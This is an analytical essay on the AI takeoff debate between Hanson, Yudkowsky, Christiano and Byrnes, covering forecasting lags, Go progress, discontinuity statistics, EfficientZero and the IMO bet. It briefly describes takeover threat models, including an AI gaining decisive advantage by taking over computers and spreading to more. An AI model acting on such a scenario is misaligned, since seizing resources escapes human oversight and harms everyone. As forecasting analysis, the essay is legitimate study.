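All these comparisons use models that the public can test, and as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Companies also hold back what they learn. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in the fall of 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public knew nothing of AlphaGo Zero during the six months that DeepMind's paper spent at *Nature*, and a similar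 delay today would be longer than most of the lags in the table.

The same lag matters more when AI improves faster. If some measure of ability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a leader 4.4 months ahead can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lead stayed the same, it could handle tasks 21 times as long.

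But the lag might shrink, because followers would also have faster AI to help them. If L shrank in proportion to D, the leader would stay ahead by a factor of 1.74 no matter how fast progress became. Hanson's view fits a world where followers catch up faster as progress speeds up, whereas Yudkowsky's requires the leader to speed up without the followers, for instance because it keeps its best AI for its own use. Today's lags come from a period in which companies sold their best models within months, and followers could study those models or train on their answers. The lags are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the leader stopped selling.

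### A new kind of AI from a small team

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that none of these lags matter much, because language models will never become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a far more powerful kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, and its design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome. Humans used that same design, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes thinks the algorithm runs mostly in the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, though nobody yet knows how these units work.

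Byrnes offers guesses about what would follow:

- Training this kind of AI to human level from scratch would take about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022.
- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that assumes millions of person-years for the same step.
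- That step would last at most two years and might happen within a single training run.

Byrnes uses Go to explain why so little work would remain. Language models quickly become useful by imitating human text, but he expects imitation to stop helping near the limits of human knowledge. The new AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. By the time it could do anything that language models could not, it would have most of what it needed to surpass people too. Its developers could then make it larger and faster and run many copies. He challenges people who expect gradual progress to name an obstacle that would hold such an AI back through hundreds of person-years of further work after it had already become impressive.

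This takeoff would be local without any recursive self-improvement. The developers would need little money, so they would have no reason to sell early versions, and rivals might learn nothing until it was too late. But the low cost would also make it easier for rivals to catch up. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it is known. For the takeoff to stay local, the first group would have to keep the method secret, or its AI would have to gain a decisive advantage before anyone else caught up. He thinks the AI probably could gain that advantage, for instance by taking over computers and using them to take over more.

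Several readers thought that a weaker version of the new AI would come first. One expected developers to combine early versions with language models and put them to use, which would give the world some warning. The same reader doubted that a simple core means quick progress, because today's language models took many years to develop even though a 30-page guide could explain their essentials. Another argued that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful separately. A third answered that someone who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place. This is a fair reply, but researchers are not simply copying a finished design, and they have good reason to look for partial versions that are already useful.

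Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, to show that a discovery can take a long time despite a large reward. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. His point about hard discoveries still holds, but the proof makes his prediction that language models will remain ordinary research tools less plausible. If AI helps to find the new algorithm, the companies with the most AI and computers are more likely to find it than a small independent team.

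The reader who expected early versions to be useful gave the small-team scenario about a 3 percent chance. The reader defined this scenario as a team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips taking an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. The same reader counted the enormous investment in AI as evidence for a slower takeoff, with a likelihood ratio of about 2. That ratio would move someone who thought the two kinds of takeoff equally likely to 67 percent for the slower one, but would hardly affect someone who was already confident.

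The reader also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. During its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to beyond the best in about 25 hours, which fits Byrnes's picture. But Go programs in general took many years to cover the range of human ability, and much of that progress came from imitating human games. The reader expected any new kind of AI to work first on a very large cluster, and on cheap hardware only after more than a year of further improvements. This happened in Go, where DeepMind needed thousands of specialized chips in 2017 and Wu used fewer than 30 graphics processors in 2019.

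## How much should one more powerful narrow tool change anyone's mind?

In his October 2017 reply, Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero with tools that programmers have used for decades, such as sorting. Merge sort, a common method, splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. The program is about twenty lines long and sorts a million names with about 20 million comparisons, which takes a computer about a second. A person making one comparison every second, day and night, would need more than seven months.

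Hanson's other example was linear regression, which predicts a quantity from several measurements, such as the price of a house from its size and age. If X is a table of the measurements for past sales and y is the list of prices, the best weights for the measurements are

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

"Best" here means that these weights minimize the sum of the squared errors. The main step is inverting a matrix, a general operation with many other uses.

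Both tools are simple, general and far better than people at what they do, yet neither brought AGI close. Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero another tool of this kind. He praised its developers, expected more such tools to follow, and said he had never claimed the list was complete. But he doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool AGI would need, or even close to the last.

He then argued that most software solves problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and that the main difficulty is usually managing the complexity. An airline's booking system, for example, sorts flights and predicts demand, but much of its code deals with refunds, missed connections and misspelled names. A better sorting method would leave nearly all of that work to do. He therefore expected architecture to matter less in broad systems than in simple tools.

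Hanson also described the opposing view, that once people have enough simple tools and some data, a few fairly obvious combinations might do almost every job in the economy. The team that finds the last missing tool might then foom. He disagreed, but accepted that neither view was easy to prove wrong. Both views allow for new tools, so finding one does little to decide between them. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2011 that about ten major insights were still missing. If AlphaGo Zero supplied one of them, his view implies that about nine remained and AGI was closer, but that doesn't make his view more likely to be right.

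In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson gave a reason to expect that many tools will matter. In schools, companies and nations, he said, most of the value of what people know lies in many specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. How much the general tools matter depends on how steeply value falls from one tool to the next. Suppose there are 10,000 tools, and the tool ranked r is worth 1/r as much as the best one. The top ten then provide 30 percent of the total value. If value falls as 1/r² instead, a team with only the top ten would have 94 percent. AlphaGo Zero was one valuable tool, and one tool cannot show how steeply value falls across the rest.

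### Striking events and quiet days

Some readers thought that Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as no evidence at all. He evidently responded in a comment below his reply, since the comment defends his argument in the first person, with an analogy to terror attacks. A big attack is some evidence that attacks have become more frequent or more harmful, but each day without one is then slight evidence of the opposite. Big attacks will happen now and then even at a constant rate, and the whole record, including the quiet days, may be "an evidential wash".

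The Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate, makes this exact. If powerful new tools arrive at a rate of r per year, the probability of n arrivals in t years is

P(n) = (r·t)ⁿ · e^(−r·t) / n!

Suppose the rate is either 1 a year or 0.5 a year.

| Observation | Probability at 1 a year | Probability at 0.5 a year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
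| One tool in one year | 0.368 | 0.303 | 1.21 to 1 for the higher rate |
| One tool in 1.39 years | 0.347 | 0.347 | 1 to 1 |
| One tool in two years | 0.271 | 0.368 | 1.36 to 1 for the lower rate |
| No tool in one year | 0.368 | 0.607 | 1.65 to 1 for the lower rate |

The odds in favor of the higher rate double on the day a tool arrives. Each day without a new tool then lowers them by about 0.14 percent, so after 506 such days they are back where they started. Nearly all writing about the evidence appears on the day a tool arrives.

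The result also depends on when the count begins. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about 1.6 years before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Counting from just after that match gives one arrival in 1.6 years, which favors the lower rate by 1.1 to 1. Counting from just before it gives two, which favors the higher rate by 1.8 to 1. A fair count needs a starting date chosen independently of the events.

Even with a fair count, if the true rate is 1 a year, it takes about twelve years on average to reach odds of 10 to 1 against the lower rate. This supports Hanson's view that a single new tool should change people's minds only a little.

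Hanson wrote that the record of AI tools may cancel out, but he did not show that it does. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a lump, but no larger than one would expect from the previous seventy years of computing. He added that each boom in AI since the 1930s had produced demonstrations that seemed just as impressive at the time. That was an informed judgment, but he had no count of tools and dates to support it.

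### A broader tool, and a run of successes

The analogy treats all tools as equal. One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero's method gave a bigger advantage on a wider range of tasks than earlier tools had. Someone, apparently Hanson, simply denied this. The denial was right about the range of tasks in 2017, when sorting was part of almost every database and AlphaGo Zero's method had mastered one game. But AlphaGo Zero's method can produce a new skill for each new game, while a sorting program does the same thing wherever people use it. The reader was pointing to this different kind of breadth, which a count of tools leaves out.

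The Poisson model can include breadth. A tool is broad if it replaces specialized methods in many fields. Suppose that 10 percent of new tools are broad in a world where new tools arrive once a year, and 2 percent are broad in a world where they arrive every two years. A broad tool then multiplies the likelihood ratio for its arrival by 5 (10/2), and a narrow tool multiplies it by 0.92 (90/98).

- A broad tool in one year favors the first world by 6.1 to 1, and a narrow one by 1.1 to 1.
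- A broad tool in two years still favors the first world, by 3.7 to 1. A narrow one favors the second world, by 1.5 to 1.

It would take 4.6 years without another tool, rather than 1.39, to offset the evidence from a broad tool's arrival. These percentages are invented, but they show why the two sides could agree on how often tools arrive and still disagree about AlphaGo Zero. Much depended on whether its method would work outside board games, which nobody knew in October 2017.

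The same reader also objected that AlphaGo Zero replaced complicated parts and played better without them. The first AlphaGo gave its network 48 layers of information about the board, many of them designed by people who knew Go, such as how many stones a move would capture. AlphaGo Zero's network received 17, which showed only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. DeepMind also removed a separate, faster program that had played positions out to the end of the game. If a system's ability comes mostly from accumulated detail, removing detail should usually make it worse. The improvement is therefore more likely on Yudkowsky's view than on Hanson's, at least for Go.

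Another participant saw two possible explanations. Simple systems might be steadily replacing complicated ones throughout AI, or neural networks might have just become practical, with people trying the simplest uses first. In the first case, the process would have to repeat at higher levels, with researchers tuning part of a design by hand and then finding an insight that let the system learn that part itself. In the second, further progress would come as it does in ordinary software, by adding subsystems and handling more special cases. Someone replied that the second explanation had strong points in its favor, such as the lack of any comparable success in learning from unlabeled data. Language models have since succeeded by learning mainly from predicting unlabeled text, so that point no longer holds.

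Even so, this person was starting to see a pattern, and called AlphaGo Zero a third or fourth data point rather than a first. As a commenter in the same discussion pointed out, similar neural networks had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games. How much this adds depends on how closely the successes are related. Three independent arrivals in one year would favor the higher rate by 4.9 to 1, but if all three followed automatically from one discovery, they would count as one arrival and favor it by only 1.21 to 1.

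The correct calculation uses the probability of each later success given the earlier ones. Suppose the first success makes each of the next two 80 percent likely in the world with more tools and 60 percent likely in the other. The combined likelihood ratio is then 1.21 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 2.2 to 1. Police would make a similar correction if one group carried out three bombings on the same morning. The run of successes with neural networks is stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero alone, but much weaker than the same number of unrelated discoveries would be.

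### What "simple" and "complex" mean

Hanson wrote that the best evidence is the actual complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. The human brain is arguably one such system, and artificial ones would provide more evidence once they exist. Until then, people could study how complexity is distributed across the strongest and broadest systems available, even if these fall far short of AGI.

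One reader said that two findings would push them toward Yudkowsky's view: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. A reply that also appears to be Hanson's accepted this as a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence.

But nobody had defined complexity. Another reader pointed out that an ordinary image-recognition network is complex compared with linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero is complex compared with such a network. If AGI always needs something more complex than whatever DeepMind has just built, appealing to complexity explains nothing. The number of parts isn't a good measure of complexity either. Someone else in the discussion observed that a bucket of water has about 6 × 10²⁶ hydrogen bonds but isn't hard to understand.

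A better measure is the length of the shortest complete description of a system. For the brain, some participants started from the human genome, which holds roughly 770 megabytes. One participant objected that a genome is useless without a cell to read it, just as a short list of numbers can "encode" a whole film only if the player already contains every frame. The reply was that the genome also describes most of the cell's machinery, so a full description might need only a few hundred megabytes more. That total would still include instructions for the liver and the skin. The brain shows that some amount of complexity is enough for general intelligence, but it is weak evidence about the minimum needed.

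The brain has no separate module for each science, but that does not prove it is simple. One participant compared it to a toolbox, which has no single tool for building wardrobes. Each tool does a small part of many jobs, and someone can build almost anything by combining them. A brain made of many specialized parts could be general in the same way.

The length of a description also explains why AlphaGo Zero and a language model are such different cases. If a training program runs on fixed data with fixed random numbers, it always produces the same network, so

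K(trained network) ≤ K(training program) + K(data)

where K is the length of the shortest description, and K(training program) includes the random numbers or a short rule for generating them. AlphaGo Zero generated its own games from the rules of Go, so K(data) is tiny. All the Go knowledge in its weights follows from a fairly short program and a great deal of computing. The content of a language model came from people, so a description of its training would have to include a vast amount of text.

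### The test applied to language models

Language models are the broadest AI systems so far, so they are the best subjects for Hanson's test. Leading companies now publish little about how they build their models, but Meta described Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, in unusual detail.

| | AlphaGo Zero, long run | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design | One residual network, with tree search | One transformer |
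| Learned weights | About 47 million | 405 billion |
| What people supplied | The rules of Go | About 15 trillion tokens of text |
| Training | One repeated loop | Three stages of learning to predict text, then six rounds of fine-tuning |

The basic design is still simple. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program that can train a copy of the smallest GPT-2, defines the network in about 300 lines of code and the training in about 300 more. It relies on much larger software libraries, as most software does.

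Preparing the data is far more complicated. Meta's engineers removed duplicates, personal information and low-quality pages, and trained separate programs to recognize useful text. Their final mixture was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in languages other than English. They named managing complexity as one of the three main levers for building a good model, along with data and scale. This sounds like Hanson's view, but they managed complexity by choosing a plain design and a fairly simple training procedure, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would have expected.

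DeepSeek's reasoning models show what a developer adds to make a system broader. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with only one stage of reinforcement learning, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek-R1, meant as a general assistant, took four stages: training on a small set of worked examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning, further training on about 800,000 selected answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. One simple tool was enough for problems whose answers a computer could check, but the broader product needed more parts. Hanson's argument predicts this pattern, although four stages are far fewer than the thousands of special cases in a booking system.

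Agents add another layer of software that lets a language model run programs, search files and act on the results. This layer can be very small. In 2025, researchers from Princeton and Stanford released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of code. It lets a model type commands into a computer, and with a good model it fixed about 65 percent of the software problems in a test that was standard at the time. Commercial agents add permissions, memory and safety checks. Agents also depend on operating systems and other software with many millions of lines of code, but so do human programmers.

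After GPT-4 came out in 2023, one participant in a later discussion of the debate bet that within two to three years a system would match its performance and efficiency with extremely simple code and few clever tricks. Two later models each met only part of the prediction. Llama 3.1 405B roughly matched the original GPT-4 with a plain design, but by outside estimates it took more computing to train. DeepSeek-V3 matched it with much less computing, but only with many refinements to the network and to how the chips share the work.

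On this evidence, the broadest AI systems have a simple design and very complex content. Hanson expected the complex content, and argued that finding the last tool would not let a team foom because it would still have to assemble all the complicated detail. His conclusion also required that assembly to be slow, but training now does much of it automatically, in months, so a single company can build a very complex system without taking long.

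In 2017, one of Hanson's readers suggested that AI might also take over the combining of tools. If every problem needs its own complicated solver, a system could learn to produce the right solver from a description of the problem. Coding models already do this for much ordinary software. As they improve, complexity becomes less of an obstacle both to a single project and to its rivals, who can train on much of the same text and use their own coding models. We therefore cannot determine whether a takeoff would be local by measuring complexity alone.

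### Hanson's views since the rise of language models

In 2019 Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. As language models improved, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. *Updating my AI timelines*, one forecaster's account of doing so, mentions Hanson as one of the few people who had not.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023), Hanson acknowledged an impressive burst of progress. He wrote that the best AIs now seemed to pass the Turing test, since people mostly could not tell them from humans in conversation. But he called AIs "still quite weak" and thought they were a long way from having a big economic impact. AI has become much stronger since then, but his argument about takeoff did not rely on AI being weak. He wrote that progress had rarely depended on single breakthroughs, even in periods of very fast change such as the industrial revolution,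 and that the best AIs in each area had many competitors of similar ability.

The same essay puts the probability of a disastrous foom at much less than 1 percent. *[Linkpost] What are reasonable AI fears?*, a forum post, quotes his reasons from it. He argues that advances are rarely very lumpy, that technologies rarely improve abilities broadly, and that one project rarely keeps a powerful technology secret for long. A technology with all three properties should be rarer still. His scenario also requires the AI to become an agent and its goals to change radically without its owners noticing. The estimate therefore covers a narrower event than a local takeoff, which could happen without any change of goals.

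One reader of the excerpts objected that the first two properties tend to occur together, because an AI that could improve itself might produce advances that are both large and broad. If each of the three properties has a probability of 10 percent and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 percent. If a very lumpy advance has a 50 percent chance of being broad, the chance of all three rises to 0.5 percent. Hanson's multiplication therefore requires care about independence, as does counting AlphaGo Zero and its relatives as separate discoveries.

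The Cognitive Revolution's *Is AGI Far?* (2024), a podcast interview with Hanson, includes a segment on reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. This looks shorter than his 2019 estimate. But the segment comes just after one on a centuries-long pause in innovation, so the figure may be the time available before such a pause rather than a forecast. In another segment, Hanson argues that chess and routine benchmarks are poor predictors of how AI will perform in the economy, which is close to what he had said about Go.

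In about 2026, Hanson told the host of Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* that he still saw a substantial chance that ems would be the first human-level AI, though he expected them later than he once had. He attributed the delay to a decline in humanity's ability to evolve culturally. He also said that language models could still develop in a vast number of directions.

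In the same interview he rejected the idea that AI might benefit only a handful of people. When modern humans took over from their relatives, he guessed, perhaps 10 percent of the earlier population was part of the group that grew. When farming spread, about half of the new farmers in an area were locals who had taken it up. Industry began in northern Europe and then drew in much of the world. By comparison, six people out of eight billion seemed to him absurdly few. These cases support his expectation that gains will spread. But in each of them growth required more people to join in, and a company that can run more copies of its AI may have less need to recruit anyone.

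## Was Go a sudden jump, and would a jump favour local takeoff?

Yudkowsky also argued from the speed of progress in Go. Before October 2015, no program had beaten a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a head start. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than any professional. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that rapid gains do not require recursive self-improvement. How well this supports his argument depends on how fast Go programs were already improving, and on whether a break from that trend would be evidence for local takeoff.

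### Computer Go before AlphaGo

Amateur Go players start at about 30 kyu and work up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. One rank is worth roughly one stone of head start. Katja Grace's 2013 survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the best programs had gained about one rank a year, though progress was uneven. In the 1990s, the winner of the Ing Cup, a computer Go tournament, played strong young players for prizes. The head start a program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not fall at all over another three years.

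computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* gives several reasons for the improvement. From about 2000 to 2006 faster computers hardly helped, because Go programs could not make good use of them. A new form of tree search changed that in 2006. Programmers began to try deep neural networks in late 2014, and large companies put serious money into Go soon afterwards.

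In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend and forecast superhuman play in four years. Miles Brundage reports this forecast in his essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published the day before the Lee Sedol match, and counts it as one year off. On the scale used by computer-go.info, the strongest professionals are equal to an amateur 9 dan, so a program that played at 5 dan in 2011 and gained one dan a year would reach their level in 2015.

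Progress then slowed, so someone who repeated the exercise in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another ten years. Michael Bowling, who works on game-playing AI, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five at most. Around the time of AlphaGo's first matches, other programs were also improving faster. One from Facebook gained two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen, another leading program, briefly reached 7 dan. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of a trend set by small teams using modest computers.

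### How much of the gain came from hardware

For the first AlphaGo paper, DeepMind tested the old and new programs and rated them on the same Elo scale. Crazy Stone, then ranked 6 dan, was rated 1,929, and Pachi, ranked 2 dan, was rated 1,298. One rank was therefore worth about 160 points, which is about how much Go programs had improved each year before AlphaGo.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of progress at the old pace |
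|---|---|---|---|
| One machine with one graphics processor | about 2,200 | about 270 | under 2 |
| Many machines, as against Fan Hui in October 2015 | 3,140 | about 1,210 | about 8 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 3,739 | about 1,810 | about 11 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | about 3,260 | about 20 |

These are rough figures. The last rows probably overstate the gain in years, since a stone is worth more Elo points among stronger players.

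Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from hardware. AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan Hui, the European champion, while Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. On the smallest machine DeepMind tested, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. Extra hardware alone took it from amateur to professional strength. Brundage extended DeepMind's curve and estimated that, without any new ideas, more thinking time might raise AlphaGo's rating to about 3,500, roughly Lee Sedol's level.

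Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, enough to win about 65 percent of games against the same program on half the hardware, and that each further doubling added less. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, likewise concluded that AlphaGo's hardware had to grow exponentially for its rating to rise linearly.

Brundage would also adjust for effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while one or two worked on Facebook's program. After all these adjustments, the ideas in the first AlphaGo look like a much smaller step than its results. But a takeoff depends on what a project can do, and a company that suddenly spends a hundred times as much as its predecessors can make a real jump. It can't increase spending that much very often, though, and rich competitors can do the same. Hardware for playing matches doesn't explain the later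 gains either, since AlphaGo Zero used far less of it than AlphaGo Lee.

Whether Go looks like a sudden jump also depends on the period one chooses. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. Yudkowsky's two years were the last and fastest part of decades of progress.

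### How common jumps are

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as progress far above what one would expect from the past trend, and measures it in years:

size = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 today, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

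*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports results for 37 technological trends (38 in the project's tables). About a third had at least one large jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend. In an average year, the chance of such a jump in a given trend was about 0.1 percent, but these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress. Nuclear weapons, for example, equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in the energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the figures are more like an upper limit than a fair estimate for technology in general.

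Go was not one of the trends in the study. By the rough figures above, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was about eight years ahead of the old pace, just short of a moderate jump. AlphaGo Zero was about 18 years ahead, but DeepMind reached that level through several programs. That looks more like a change in the rate of progress, which is a common pattern. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more.

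In a discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Bensinger questioned whether such statistics are relevant, since an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as people on modest hardware either exists or doesn't, whatever the usual size of innovations. That is true, but nobody knows whether it exists, so the statistics can still inform an estimate of how likely it is. Similarly, before testing a patient, a doctor starts from how common the disease is, although the patient either has it or doesn't. Anyone with good evidence about the algorithm itself should give the statistics less weight.

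### Jumps and leads

A jump concerns how progress is spread over time, while locality concerns how it is spread among projects, and one can occur without the other. In 1986 researchers found a new family of superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. The record temperature for superconductivity rose from about 30 to 125 kelvin in two years, as one discovery in the family led to others. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners lost money on it for years and sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

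A project can also get far ahead of its rivals without any jump. If they start level and its abilities grow by 10 percent a month while theirs grow by 5 percent, it will be about nine times as capable as they are after four years, though no single month will look remarkable.

A jump in Go still has some bearing on local takeoff. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that one party could probably gain a decisive advantage only through a large discontinuity. This is most plausible for a takeover that surprises everyone, because a gradual lead gives others time to respond. A jump in Go therefore makes the kind of discontinuity that a local takeoff needs a little more believable. It is only weak evidence against Hanson's view, because he had always allowed for large innovations in single products. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous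 takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, notes that Hanson would not care if Go had a discontinuity even inside DeepMind, but that Christiano might.

Christiano had more at stake because he was defending smooth progress itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he took over the gradualist side of the argument with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, as Hanson's forecast about ems came to look less likely. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

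Yudkowsky answered the essay in a transcript that he and Christiano published in 2021. He wrote that AlphaGo contained little new AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". He inferred that a predecessor with 95 percent of an invention's technology can have less than 10 percent of its effect. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had built a cryptocurrency that handled a tenth as many transactions, and the Wright brothers' prototypes were not planes that flew 80 percent slower. He expected the economy to keep growing at about its usual rate until a powerful AI suddenly ended the world.

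### Christiano's explanation of Go

In a September 2021 conversation that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky later published, Christiano said that Yudkowsky seemed to overestimate AlphaGo's jump. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought neural networks had produced a noticeable jump in chess programs.

AlphaZero allows a rough check. It scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish (28 wins and 72 draws), which corresponds to a lead of about

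400 × log₁₀(64/36) ≈ 100 Elo points

Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 points a year, so this was two years of progress, and AlphaZero had the advantage of much faster hardware. In Go, much the same method from the same laboratory brought the equivalent of many more years. (Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which keeps the gaps between them small, so the comparison is inexact.)

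Christiano explains such differences by arguing that progress is smooth where many people compete. Chess programmers had competed for decades, some of them commercially. Few people competed in computer Go, which was worth little money, and Grace found that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the programs. A well-funded team could therefore find large improvements that nobody had tried for. Work on AGI will be worth an enormous amount, so Christiano expects many people to work on it and few easy gains to be left.

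How crowded a field is depends partly on how broadly it is defined. Few people wrote Go programs in 2014, but thousands worked on neural networks, and DeepMind succeeded by applying neural networks to Go. If jumps happen when people apply a busy field's methods to a neglected one, they could happen in neglected parts of AGI research too.

### EfficientZero

The same argument came up again in November 2021 over another game-playing program. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, introduced EfficientZero, a program built on DeepMind's MuZero that learned each Atari game from about two hours of play. Its median score was 116 percent of a human player's. In a conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view for the part of AI research most relevant to AGI.

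They first had to decide how to measure the jump. EfficientZero's scores were almost three times those of the best earlier method. Yudkowsky thought this number meant little and wanted to know how much more practice the earlier method would need to catch up. The writer Gwern Branwen, who was outside the discussion, estimated a factor of about four, compared with an efficient version of MuZero.

Christiano suspected the true figure was higher, but did not find a fourfold gain shocking. He guessed that methods for learning Atari games from little practice had improved fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain was roughly in line with the trend. EfficientZero also combined MuZero's search with a richer way of predicting what happens next, which a small academic group had published in 2020. Few people had worked on the problem. The gain would have surprised him more if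 DeepMind had put a similar effort into it and failed, because he might then have given a new team only a 10 to 20 percent chance of a large improvement.

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's theory had to "either defy or excuse" such a result. He added that even if nobody had worked hard on the problem in the two years since MuZero, the research that leads to AGI might be just as neglected. Christiano agreed that his view depended on that research being in the mainstream. He expected anything close to AGI to attract far more work than the language models of 2021, which had attracted far more than learning Atari games quickly.

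This was the main disagreement, and EfficientZero could not settle it. Christiano named results that would seriously challenge his explanation, such as a clever insight that led to a major application in an uncrowded field. He would have been very surprised, for example, if EfficientZero had become a crucial part of working robots. Naming such results mattered because his explanation would be empty if he could call any field neglected after it had produced a surprise. So far his assumption has held up well, since companies have spent enormous sums on the language models behind the most general AI systems. Byrnes and others who expect AGI to come from a different algorithm can still argue that the crucial research is somewhere else.

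Christiano also objected to judging a forecast by its exceptions. If he gave an event a 10 percent chance and it happened, Yudkowsky could claim credit only if he had given it a higher chance, which would have made his forecasts less accurate in the other 90 percent of cases, when such events don't happen. Christiano said he would rather make predictions in advance.

### The Olympiad bet

They managed to agree on one. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high-school students, with six problems. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. In early 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms, treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16 percent. He measured credit in bits, the logarithm to base 2 of the likelihood ratio:

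- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit.

Both men thought gold unlikely, so a result short of gold would have been only weak evidence for one man's view over the other's. Christiano would have needed nearly eight correct predictions of this kind to make up for one loss.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent. It would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent, because it would suggest that progress depends more on where people put their effort than on steady scaling. It would also suggest that his forecasts were generally overconfident.

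But he thought gold would reveal little about the deeper disagreement. It would not test whether trends continue, since AI had hardly any record at the Olympiad. Few people had invested in proving theorems by computer, so gold would not test whether crowded fields progress smoothly or show whether huge investment comes before AGI. Going from 30 to 50 percent still implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which is a substantial change of mind about speed, but he thought the contest would reveal little about continuity and did not mention locality.

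One reader thought that even doubling Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's would be far too much, because neither had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much.

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that he had lost. One reader said that by then it was hard to remember which views of AI had led to the disagreement.

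Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. None did, by his definition of "hardest". But Yudkowsky had not given a probability for this, so nobody could score it.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals showed little about how fast AI was improving. On a difficulty scale from 5 to 50, the five solved problems ranged from 5 to 25 and the unsolved one was rated 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad by May 2025, and DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, where it solved four of the six problems. Because no 2025 problem was rated between 25 and 50, the contest could not show whether a model was somewhat better than its predecessors. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, since the models got only one attempt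 and their five proofs had no logical gaps.

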